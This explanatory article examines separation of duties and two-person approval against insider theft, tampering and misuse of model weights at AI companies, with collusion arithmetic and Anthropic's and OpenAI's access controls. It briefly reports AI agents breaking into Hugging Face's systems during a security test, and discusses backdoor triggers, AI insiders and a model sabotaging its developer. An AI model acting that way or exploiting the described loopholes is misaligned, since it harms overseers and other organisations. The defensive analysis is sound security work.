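# Separation of duties in AI companies as a safeguard against insider misuse

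## What separation of duties means and what it protects in an AI company

Separation of duties is a principle of internal control in which an organisation divides a sensitive task so that no one person can both complete it and approve or conceal it. Accountants apply it to money, and computer security staff to systems. In a company that builds advanced AI, it affects who may copy a model, who may change it, and who may use it without its usual safeguards.

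Suppose an engineer maintains a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a deployed model. She can edit the prompt, release her edits to the live service, and delete entries from the log of those edits. She adds a line telling the model to play down a fault in the company's product, releases it, and deletes the log entry. A week later, a colleague notices the slanted answers. He finds no change in the log, so he cannot tell who made one or when.

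The engineer used three powers that the company had given her, each ordinary on its own, and did not have to break into anything. Suppose instead that a second engineer must approve each release and that the security team keeps the log. She can still write the line, but someone else has to read it before it reaches users, and she cannot erase the record of her attempt.

### The definition and its neighbours

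NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines separation of duties as the principle that no user should have enough privilege to misuse the system alone. In its example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. OWASP's *Separation of duties*, a short article from a non-profit software security group, separates approving an action, carrying it out and monitoring it. Auditors, who often say "segregation of duties", divide duties slightly differently. KnowledgeLeader's *Segregation of Duties and Logical Access Guide* lists custody of an asset, approval of transactions that affect it, and recording of those transactions. Under this division, whoever stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) should not also approve copies of them or keep the list of copies.

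People confuse separation of duties with three other safeguards that often appear alongside it. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs, which CertMike's *Least Privilege and Separation of Duties* calls the bare minimum. If the job of the engineer in the example is to edit prompts, release them and maintain the logs, she needs every permission she has, so her access satisfies least privilege. It still violates separation of duties, which limits the powers one job may combine. A company can also separate duties correctly and still give people more access than their jobs need.

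Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before an action goes ahead. NIST treats it as one form of separation of duties, which the system enforces at the moment of access. Any authorised user may start the operation, and any other authorised user may complete it. The two can have the same job and powers. Either person could still conceal misuse if they can edit the log afterwards. Separation can also be a standing division, in which members of the security team never hold release rights.

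Monitoring means recording what people do and examining the record. It does not block anything by itself, and its value depends on who controls it. Under NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, the security staff who administer access should therefore not also administer audit.

### Who touches a model, from training to release

The people with technical access to a model fall into three job functions. Developers build and train models. Operators run the models and their infrastructure, including the computing clusters, storage, and servers that handle user requests. Security staff control and monitor access. Real job titles don't match these functions exactly, and one person at a young company may perform all three.

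During training, developers choose the data, write the training code and decide how to score the results. They often scrape the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study that drew heavily on interviews with 32 experts. Operators keep the training cluster running and restart failed jobs, so they also have access to the training run. Security staff decide which accounts can access the cluster.

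The finished weights then go into storage. RAND estimates that a leading model's weights fill terabytes. Operators administer the storage and security staff set its permissions, but few other people need to read the file. Many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture, which is the design of the network before training. But most work with the weights can go through an interface that runs the model and returns its output without letting anyone copy the file. A partner's staff may also need access to the weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared unreleased weights only with its technology partner Microsoft and gave other outsiders access through an interface.

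Testing brings in many more people. Evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities, often using a version that runs without some or all of its usual safeguards. Other employees start using the new model in their daily work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period of internal use at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use for about six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. The paper recommends that companies count the employees and contractors who can query a model, those who can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and those who can reach its weights, with a separate count for versions with reduced safeguards. A single total for "access" would hide how greatly these powers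 differ in what they let a person do.

At deployment, operators load the weights onto the servers that handle public requests. Developers write the system prompt and the surrounding software, someone approves the release, and security staff monitor the traffic. The cycle repeats on a smaller scale with every new prompt, patch and retrained version.

Outsiders can't easily establish how companies assign these duties. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a generic AI developer from public documents. They found fairly detailed descriptions of working controls, such as code review, access restrictions and monitoring. But they found no named holder for several governance duties, including maintaining the access policy, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model's use. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge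 that companies may well have assigned these duties internally. However, an outsider cannot check whether duties are separate without knowing who holds them.

### Theft, tampering and unauthorised use

An insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, whether an employee, a contractor, a member of a supplier's staff or, in some recent writing, an AI agent. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting of staff, use the word only for those who do betray trust. They observe that most known insiders turned after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Screening at hiring will therefore miss many of them. Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state.

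Theft has drawn the most attention of these harms because a model's weights hold the result of very expensive training in one file. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running it costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. The thief also runs the model without its owner's safeguards or monitoring.

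There is little evidence that this happens. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak need not be a theft, and neither covers incidents that companies have kept quiet or failed to notice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, based on a judgement about exposure rather than a measured rate. It warns that an insider could take years of research in minutes.

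Research secrets are also worth stealing, and access to them is harder to restrict. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A company can require a second person to approve access to a file, but it has no equivalent control for an idea that forty researchers discuss every day.

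Tampering means changing a model, or what goes into it, without authorisation. The target may be training data, training code, the system prompt or the tests that decide whether a model is fit for release. For example, a saboteur can plant a hidden behaviour by adding training examples that pair an odd phrase with a harmful response. The model then behaves normally until someone supplies the phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on such hidden behaviours, notes that insiders can plant these triggers or poison training data without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. Delaney and colleagues add that the damage can compound because companies use existing models to generate training data and grade new models. A corrupted model or grader may pass its faults on, and staff may struggle to detect them.

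In unauthorised use, an employee with access to an unrestricted model uses it for a private purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical insider who strips a model's safety filters and has it run a large cyberattack; Delaney and colleagues also name bioweapons development. The employee doesn't need to copy or change anything, so the record of their prompts may be the only trace. Control of the logs therefore matters more for this harm than anything else.

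### When the insider is a supplier's account

An AI company also depends on outside code, tools, build systems and suppliers, known together as its software supply chain. Some suppliers hold accounts inside the company's systems for maintenance or contracted development. An attacker who steals the password or access key for such an account gets the supplier's access, including the freedom to work from inside the perimeter, because the systems can check credentials but not intentions. *AC-6 Least Privilege*, a copy of NIST's control, therefore treats misuse by authorised users and misuse by outsiders who have compromised accounts as a single concern, and calls for organisations to log the use of privileged functions.

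Separation of duties protects against a stolen account in much the same way as it protects against a dishonest employee. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing supply chain risk, suggests preventing contracted developers from moving their own code into production. An attacker who takes over a contractor's account can then write malicious code but cannot release it. The protection fails if the attacker also takes over an approver's account, because the system cannot distinguish one person using two stolen accounts from two people who agree.

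### Powers that one person should not combine

Several of the pairs in the table below come from general practice. ISMS.online, a compliance vendor, lists activities that the 2022 edition of the ISO 27001 security standard separates: requesting, approving and implementing access rights; designing, implementing and reviewing code; developing software and administering production systems. The separation of access administration from audit comes from NIST. The remaining pairs apply the same test to powers specific to an AI company, which is whether one person holding both could do harm and also approve or hide it.

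| Powers to keep apart | What one person with both could do | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and approving it | Put a hidden function into training or serving code and pass it as reviewed | Tampering |
| Developing software and administering live systems | Run code on the public service that nobody else has seen | Tampering |
| Editing a system prompt and releasing it | Change how a model answers its users, unread by any colleague | Tampering |
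| Supplying training data and choosing the tests of the finished model | Plant a trigger and pick tests that will not set it off | Tampering |
| Requesting access and granting it | Give themselves the right to read the weights | Theft |
| Storing weights and approving transfers of them | Copy the weights out and sign the copy off as a routine backup | Theft |
| Administering access and administering audit | Create a spare account, use it, and leave it out of the next review | Theft or unauthorised use |
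| Using an unrestricted model and controlling its logs | Obtain forbidden help from the model and delete the conversation | Unauthorised use |

No company can separate every pair of incompatible duties, and a small team may be unable to separate most of them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, wrote the *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* for checking government systems. The manual calls for managers to identify incompatible duties according to risk, divide them where they can, and use alternative controls where they can't. One such compensating control could be a weekly review of the logs by somebody outside the team. This is usually weaker than separating the duties because the review happens after the act, and a company can't get model weights back once they have left. GAO also singles out management override, in which a senior person uses their authority to bypass a control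 that binds everyone else.

### What the principle cannot do

Even perfect separation of duties does not stop two or more people who collude to defeat it. NIST's control text, as STIG Viewer gives it, claims only to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". P-SSCRM suggests that separation can also prevent collusion, which overstates the case. Separation may deter some people, because a would-be thief must ask for help from a colleague who might report them.

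Separation of duties also does not prevent harm that a person can do entirely within their legitimate duties. A tester whose job is to ask an unrestricted model about pathogens can remember the answer and misuse it later. Her request was authorised, the log is complete and accurate, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a researcher who invents a training method can describe it to a competitor. She has to know the method to do her job, and she can tell someone about it without a second person's approval.

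## How the rules work, and the arithmetic of collusion

### Two keys, and two kinds of consistency

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure computers, including least privilege and separation of privilege. Separation of privilege holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than one needing only one. They credited the idea to the computer scientist Roger Needham and noted that it was already used for bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

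A two-key lock is useful because, after closing it, the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single mistake, trick or betrayal will open it. If one person holds both keys, the second adds almost nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a human the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. Two-person approval is supposed to work as both a second key and a prescript. An approver who agrees to everything supplies the key without judging whether the access is necessary.

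Twelve years later David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied separation to business records. They argued that military security had concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. Their model relies on two mechanisms. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which users can change important data only by running approved programs that keep the records consistent with one another. A bank's transfer program, for example, debits one account whenever it credits another.

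Such a program cannot verify that the goods on an invoice arrived, because a computer usually cannot monitor the warehouse. Clark and Wilson's second mechanism, separation of duties, addresses this gap by having different people order the goods, confirm the delivery, check the invoice and authorise the payment. Faking a purchase then requires several of them to tell matching lies.

To enforce this, the system stores a list of triples, each naming a user, a program and the data that the user may change with it. Somebody must certify that the list does not let one user perform incompatible steps, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. Each program also writes to a log that users can add to but not alter. Under these rules, an engineer at an AI company could run the release program on a system prompt but could not edit the live prompt by hand. The person who decides who may run the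 release program could not run it herself. Several professional and government bodies held a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation bars a person from holding two incompatible roles at once. Under a static rule, someone who writes training code cannot approve any training code. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same item, so two engineers can review each other's changes but cannot approve their own. This suits small teams, which may not have enough people to fill permanently separate roles. However, the system has to record who performed each step on each item, while a static rule needs only an up-to-date list of who holds each role.

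Clark and Wilson's certified list is static and does not fit every sensible arrangement. In 1990 Nash and Poland described a widely used security product for financial transactions that divided authorising officers into two groups with no members in common. Each day the business chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed the agreement of one from each. Nash and Poland considered this a sound policy, but it failed the Clark-Wilson rules.

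Many systems use role-based access control, which gives people permissions through their job roles. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr) showed that the standard version cannot express a dynamic rule about individual items. A company that wants to enforce "nobody approves their own change" therefore needs more than roles, such as a review tool that compares the approver's name with the author's.

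Both kinds of separation have loopholes. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe Bob, who places an order and then changes jobs. His new job lets him pay for orders but not place them, so he can pay for his own order without ever having held both powers at once. An engineer who submits a change to training code on Friday and joins the release team on Monday is in the same position. The company can close the gap by settling or reassigning a person's open items before changing their role.

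The other loophole arises because some access-control standards use the name "dynamic separation of duty" for a rule that only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same login session. As Li and colleagues point out, the user can log out, log in again under the other role and finish the task alone. The rule serves least privilege rather than separation of duties.

### Requiring any k people out of n

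For the most sensitive actions, a company may want three or more people to agree without depending on any particular three. A k-of-n rule lets any k members of a group of n act together. Physical locks quickly become impractical for this. If a cabinet must open for any six of eleven scientists but not for any five, it needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to split a secret among several people so that each holds a single piece no longer than the secret itself. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover the secret number 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. The first person gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10, the second gets its height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third gets its height at x = 3, which is 16. Any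 two of these points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point alone doesn't help, because a line can be drawn through it from any possible secret on the vertical axis.

For larger k, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 randomly chosen coefficients:

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here D is the secret, and person i receives q(i). The real scheme uses remainders after division by a prime number in place of ordinary arithmetic, so all possible secrets look equally likely to someone who holds only k − 1 pieces.

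Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques with a secret digital key. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the key, and a machine that receives any three cards rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to sign a cheque. If five executives hold cards, the company can still sign after losing two of them, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key. Any three of the five executives can block a signature by refusing to take part.

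A company can weaken the scheme by giving one person enough pieces to act alone. Shamir noted that the president could receive three pieces and sign alone, which amounts to management override built into the scheme. The people who combine their pieces can also cheat. In the example above, the first two people recover the secret by doubling the first number and subtracting the second, which gives 20 − 13 = 7. If the first person submits 11 instead of 10, the pair get 9. He knows that his lie added 2, so only he can work out the real secret. Tompa and Woll, in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters*, showed that the original scheme does not protect against this and proposed a small repair.

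### Checking that a task really needs k people

It is harder than it looks to tell whether a list of permissions achieves any of this. Li and colleagues define the goal precisely. A task needs a set of n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and the policy holds if no group of k − 1 users has all of them between its members. Writing P(u) for the permissions of user u, every such group must satisfy:

P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

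In one example, buying goods takes four permissions, and the policy requires at least three people to be involved. Alice belongs to the warehouse and finance teams, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob belongs to accounting and quality control, so he can process invoices and place orders. The policy fails because Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them and can complete a purchase without a third person.

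Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a separation-of-duties policy holds is coNP-complete in general. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Once somebody has found a group that can break the policy, adding up its members' permissions is enough to prove the failure. To show that the policy holds, a checker may have to rule out every group that is one person short of the required number. In a company with 200 staff, a rule requiring two people means checking 200 individuals, a rule requiring three means checking 19,900 pairs, and a rule requiring six means checking about 2.5 billion groups of five. The difficulty grows with the number of people required, so the common case of two remains easy.

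Companies often declare certain roles mutually exclusive instead of checking directly whether one person could complete a task alone. A computer can quickly confirm that nobody holds two roles that exclude each other. But Li and colleagues proved that it is coNP-complete to verify that the exclusions really prevent one person from completing the task, even when each rule forbids only one pair of roles. Several roles may carry the same permission, so the checker has to consider every combination of roles that the rules still allow. An administrator can also break the guarantee later by adding a permission to an existing role, without anyone violating an exclusion. General-purpose logic solvers often handle such problems well in practice. For two-person rules, though, a company can directly compute what each person can do and repeat the check whenever access changes.

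This analysis assumes that holding one permission never leads to another, which is rarely true of administrators. Saltzer and Schroeder had raised the issue with a fictional user called O'Hara, who could read a file if he had access now, if he could change the file's access list, if he could change who may change that list, and so on. An administrator who can add herself to the group of approvers should therefore count as an approver.

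### How much a second person reduces the risk

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An AI company gives 200 people the power to perform some sensitive action. Over a year, each has a probability of 0.001 of being dishonest and trying to misuse it, independently of everybody else. With n = 200 and p = 0.001:

P(at least one dishonest) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.1814

P(exactly one dishonest) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ = 0.1639

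P(at least two dishonest) = 0.1814 − 0.1639 = 0.0175

If anyone can act alone, the chance of misuse is 18.1%. If the action needs two people and honest approvers never make mistakes, the chance falls to 1.7%, even assuming, pessimistically, that two dishonest people always find each other and succeed.

Honest approvers do make mistakes. Let q be the probability that an honest approver passes a lone insider's bad request, and let t be the number of times the insider can try. The risk becomes:

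Risk = P(at least two) + P(exactly one) × [1 − (1 − q)ᵗ]

With q = 0.3 and a single try, the overall risk is 0.0175 + 0.1639 × 0.3, or 6.7%. With three tries and no penalty for a refusal, the insider's chance of success rises from 30% to 65.7%, and the overall risk rises to 12.5%. The table shows some variations.

| Who can act | Honest approvers | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 200 | None needed | 18.1% |
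| Any 2 of 200 | Never careless | 1.7% |
| Any 3 of 200 | Never careless | 0.1% |
| Any 2 of 200 | Pass 30% of bad requests, one try | 6.7% |
| Any 2 of 200 | Pass 30% of bad requests, three tries | 12.5% |
| Any 2 of 200 | Pass 30% of bad requests, ten tries | 17.7% |
| Any 1 of 20 | None needed | 2.0% |
| Any 2 of 20 | Never careless | 0.02% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 reduces the risk about as much as adding a perfect second approver, and it does so even if nobody reads requests carefully. Doing both reduces the risk far more than either alone, because the chance that the group includes two dishonest people falls roughly with the square of its size.

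Carelessness can also add more risk than collusion. In this example, it does so once approvers mistakenly approve more than about 11% of bad requests on a single try.

### Four rules for designing approvals

The requester must not choose the approver. The 1.7% figure applies if a dishonest person can always send a request to an accomplice. If the system instead picks one of the other 199 people at random, an insider with one accomplice has a 1 in 199 chance of reaching that accomplice with each request. With careful approvers and only one request allowed, the risk drops from 1.7% to about 0.01%. Clark and Wilson recommended random selection because it leaves colluders dependent on luck. The gain is much smaller if only a handful of people are qualified to approve. If there are six, including the insider and the accomplice, the insider has a one in five chance of success.

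Refusals must be reported, because otherwise an insider can take the same request from one colleague to the next, and each sees only one slightly odd request. In the example, two-person approval loses nearly all its value after ten tries. The formula somewhat exaggerates this danger because it treats each approver's decision as independent. In practice, an obviously bad request may fail every time, and a well-disguised one may pass at the first attempt. The company can limit the insider to one attempt by sending every refusal to the security team and blocking resubmission until someone has investigated. Reporting may also discourage people from trying at all, which the formula leaves out.

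Approvers need enough knowledge to judge the request. An approver who cannot read training code will pass a skilfully hidden change almost every time, which pushes q towards 1 and the risk back towards 18.1%. Wang and Li studied policies that specify the qualifications of the people involved as well as their number. An AI company could similarly require that one approver of a training change works on the same part of the code. This would make random selection less effective, because fewer people would qualify. The company would have to decide, for each kind of action, whether ignorance or collusion is the greater danger.

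An approval must apply only to the exact action the approver agreed to. If an approver agrees to "a backup of the weights" and the requester fills in the destination afterwards, the approver has not approved the destination. Similarly, with Shamir's cheque machine, three honest executives could insert their cards to sign one cheque while someone who had tampered with the machine signed another. The request should state the file, the destination and the time limit, and the system should refuse to run anything that differs. An approval should also expire after use. For code, the approval can refer to a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that changing a single character invalidates the approval.

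### When dishonesty is not independent

The calculation also assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's, which is the weakest assumption in the example. Two colleagues may report to the same manager, who can pressure both of them. Friends may cover for each other, and laboratory experiments on pairs suggest that working together can itself encourage cheating. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee has a strong reason to seek out the colleague whose approval that employee needs. Martin and Mercer's concern about insiders directed by a capable outside party is therefore especially serious for two-person approval.

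If a lone insider can recruit a colleague 10% of the time, and approvers are perfectly careful, the risk rises to 0.0175 + 0.1639 × 0.1, or 3.4%, almost double the original 1.75%. In the extreme case, the 200 staff form 100 pairs of close associates, and each pair is either wholly honest or, with probability 0.001, wholly dishonest. The average rate of dishonesty is unchanged, but the chance of having a dishonest pair is now 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so the second approver only halves the original 18.1% risk.

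Honest mistakes can be linked too. Adding a second approver helps little if both approvers had the same training and overlook the same trick. This problem is especially serious when the reviewers are copies of one AI model. A company can reduce these links by choosing approvers from different teams with different managers, but it cannot remove them, especially in a specialised field where the few people able to judge a request have often worked together for years.

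### The price of a supervisor's silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) presents an economic model of why a supervisor might side with the person whose work she checks. In the model, a principal owns the business, an agent does the work and a supervisor reports on the agent. Output depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on conditions that the principal cannot observe. When conditions are good, the agent can produce an ordinary result with little effort and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions. She cannot forge this proof, but she can hide it and claim to have found nothing. The agent is willing to pay her to hide it because he benefits from her silence.

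The principal can deter collusion by outbidding the agent. If the agent would gain B from the supervisor's silence, he will offer her up to B, so the principal must offer her at least B for reporting. The principal can also make B smaller by tying the agent's pay less closely to results, but then the agent has less reason to work hard. Tirole concluded that coalitions between agents and supervisors can considerably reduce both the effort put into supervision and the flow of information up the hierarchy.

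In an AI company, the insider is the agent and the approver is the supervisor. Rewards for reporting might work against petty misuse, but they are unlikely to prevent the theft of model weights, because a hostile state could offer an approver far more than any bonus. The company would do better to reduce B by limiting what a single corrupt approval can release. The model also leaves out approvers who might collude without payment, to help a friend or because they share the insider's political cause.

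Later work suggests that the quality of the evidence matters a great deal. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort. It found that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. Tirole argued that a principal cannot use reports that nobody can verify. Large rewards for unverifiable accusations would also tempt people to invent them. A protected log that links each request to its approver and to the exact action therefore makes it safer for a company to reward reporting.

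The agent can also pay the supervisor in advance not to monitor at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it when monitoring takes little effort and is likely to produce information. It is harder to ignore when careful review takes hours, as it can for a large change to training code. An approver who has agreed not to look has no evidence to hide, and the log shows only a quick approval, as it would for a busy or careless approver. A company could check for both collusion and carelessness by occasionally submitting harmless test requests that a careful approver should refuse.

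## Two-person approval for access to model weights

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it published an outline of how its staff gain access to model weights. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it placed under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of these protections limit what users can get out of a model, and the rest are meant to stop people from stealing it.

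### Anthropic's four steps

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, a small device that proves its holder's identity, and give a justification. A second party must then authorise the request at the time she makes it. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Each step makes a different kind of misuse harder. Someone who tricks an engineer into revealing her password still lacks her key. The approver can question her justification, and investigators can later compare it with what she did. Because the approver decides at the time of each request, an earlier approval does not cover a new one. Because her permission expires, a thief who takes over her account a week later will not inherit it.

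Two-person approval also makes theft easier to detect. If hundreds of staff could open the weights whenever they liked, a theft would look much like ordinary work. When every legitimate access has a matching request, security staff can treat any access without one as a possible theft.

Anthropic describes the approval as peer review, which suggests that the approver is a colleague of the requester rather than a member of the security team. It does not say whether the requester chooses the approver or whether refusals are reported, and both strongly affect how well the approval protects against misuse.

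This system also departs from the rule that an approval should cover only one exact action, because the second party approves a period of access. Suppose an engineer asks for eight hours to find out why a stored copy of a model will not load. Her colleague knows about the fault and approves in good faith. In the third hour, the engineer starts copying the weights to a machine outside the company. The colleague has no role after approving the access, so another control has to stop the copying.

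Anthropic's main candidate is a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. In 2025 the company called these limits preliminary, but it hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief who had broken most of its other defences would still struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed.

The limit and the expiry strengthen each other, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, the limit is 10 megabytes per second and each permission lasts eight hours:

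Data out per session = 10 MB/s × 8 × 3,600 s = 288,000 MB = 288 GB

Sessions needed = 2,000 GB ÷ 288 GB = 6.9, so 7

The thief now needs seven approvals instead of one. If each approver independently approved 30% of bad requests, the chance of all seven approving would be 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600. The real protection is weaker, because a cover story that works once will probably work again. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their original size and then need only two sessions.

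### From the 2023 proposal to the working system

Two years earlier, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) had proposed "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical environments. Staff would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to a vault that needs two people with two keys, and pointed to similar review rules in drug manufacturing, food safety and finance. It said that large technology companies already used the pattern widely against both insiders and the most advanced outside attackers, and that young AI companies could afford it too.

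A more detailed plan followed in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It included the hardware key, the justification and an employee's approval, and limited each grant to the permissions needed for the job. Anthropic also planned research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights. These tools may matter as much as the approvals, since fewer people would have a reason to request access. The company also planned to plant fake model weights to detect anyone who opened them.

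By May 2025 Anthropic had a working system, but it was narrower than the one it had proposed. The 2023 plan applied the two-party rule to all the systems around a model, whereas the 2025 account describes it only for the weights and covers code changes under separate review rules. In its announcement, the company counted two-party authorisation among more than 100 security controls and presented it as an established practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations.

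The system also had exceptions. The first item on Anthropic's list of further work was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Anthropic did not say how many there were or whether any affected the weights. This matters because anyone with a bypass to a two-person rule can act without a second person's approval. If 50 people must seek approval and two engineers can skip it in an emergency, a thief will try to recruit one of those two or steal their accounts.

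### OpenAI's approvals

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service the company built to send each access request to approvers named in a policy. The policy can be strict or loose depending on the resource. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from multiple parties and expires after a set time unless someone renews it.

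| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Access to model weights | Access to sensitive resources, including research storage that holds weights |
| Who approves | A second party, at the time of the request | Multiple parties, under a policy for each resource |
| Proof of identity | Physical security key | Login checks that vary with the apparent risk |
| Stated reason | Required | Not mentioned |
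| When access ends | Automatically, after a limited period | After a set period, unless renewed |
| Limit on data leaving | A cap on speed, still preliminary | A list of permitted destinations |

At OpenAI, a policy specifies who can approve a request. This seems safer, but only if the policy gives the requester little choice of approver and someone else controls the policy.

The two limits on outgoing data also fail in different ways. A speed cap slows a theft to any destination. A list of permitted destinations blocks all others, but a thief can still use a permitted one. For example, a list that includes a large cloud provider's storage service may also allow transfers to the thief's own account there.

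OpenAI used GPT-4 within AccessManager to suggest roles. An employee searches for the resource she needs, and the model suggests a specific role that gives access to it, so that she does not request a broad one out of convenience. People check the suggestion. This supports least privilege and helps the approver, because a narrow request is easier to judge than one for general access to a cluster.

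Like Anthropic, OpenAI acknowledged exceptions, writing that research needs flexibility and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". Neither company published how often approvers refuse requests or how long they spend on each one. Those figures would help show whether approvers exercise any judgement. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of requests could mean that staff only ask for what they need, or that approvers don't read the requests.

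### What the companies have said since

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and moved its security plans into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In it, Anthropic (2026) commits to keeping protections for its most powerful models "at least as rigorous as those we have in place today", but says the specific tools may change. The roadmap does not mention two-party approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections.

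The roadmap's newer goals concern monitoring and isolation. By January 2027 Anthropic wants central records of all its critical development work, and AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". In May 2026 the company doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres because it had begun to build its own.

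OpenAI's recent statements have focused on what its models can access. In July 2026, during a security test, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since described raising security standards in its training and evaluation environments, at great cost and with delays to its research.

Neither the May 2024 nor the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out a procedure of request, approval and expiry like Anthropic's. The first version included a level of protection at which nobody outside the core research team could access a model's raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need, but this rule did not restrict the core team itself. The 2025 version replaced the company's own scale with security levels defined by RAND.

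### Basic and sophisticated insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers those protections had to stop. The standard required the company to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

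Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. A basic insider has neither kind of access. A junior engineer who can request an hour with the weights is therefore a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department is a basic one.

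Everyone who can use the two-party system as intended can request access, and therefore falls into the excluded group. Anthropic applies the control to these people, but claims only that it makes the theft of any one user's account less likely to expose the weights, not that it would stop the users themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its log of changes, explains the exclusion by the two harms that ASL-3 was meant to prevent. The first was that a model might help many people with basic training to build weapons. Large numbers of users would need an unguarded model for this, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one by finding a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards than by theft. It argued that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not change this risk much. The second was that a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher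 might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

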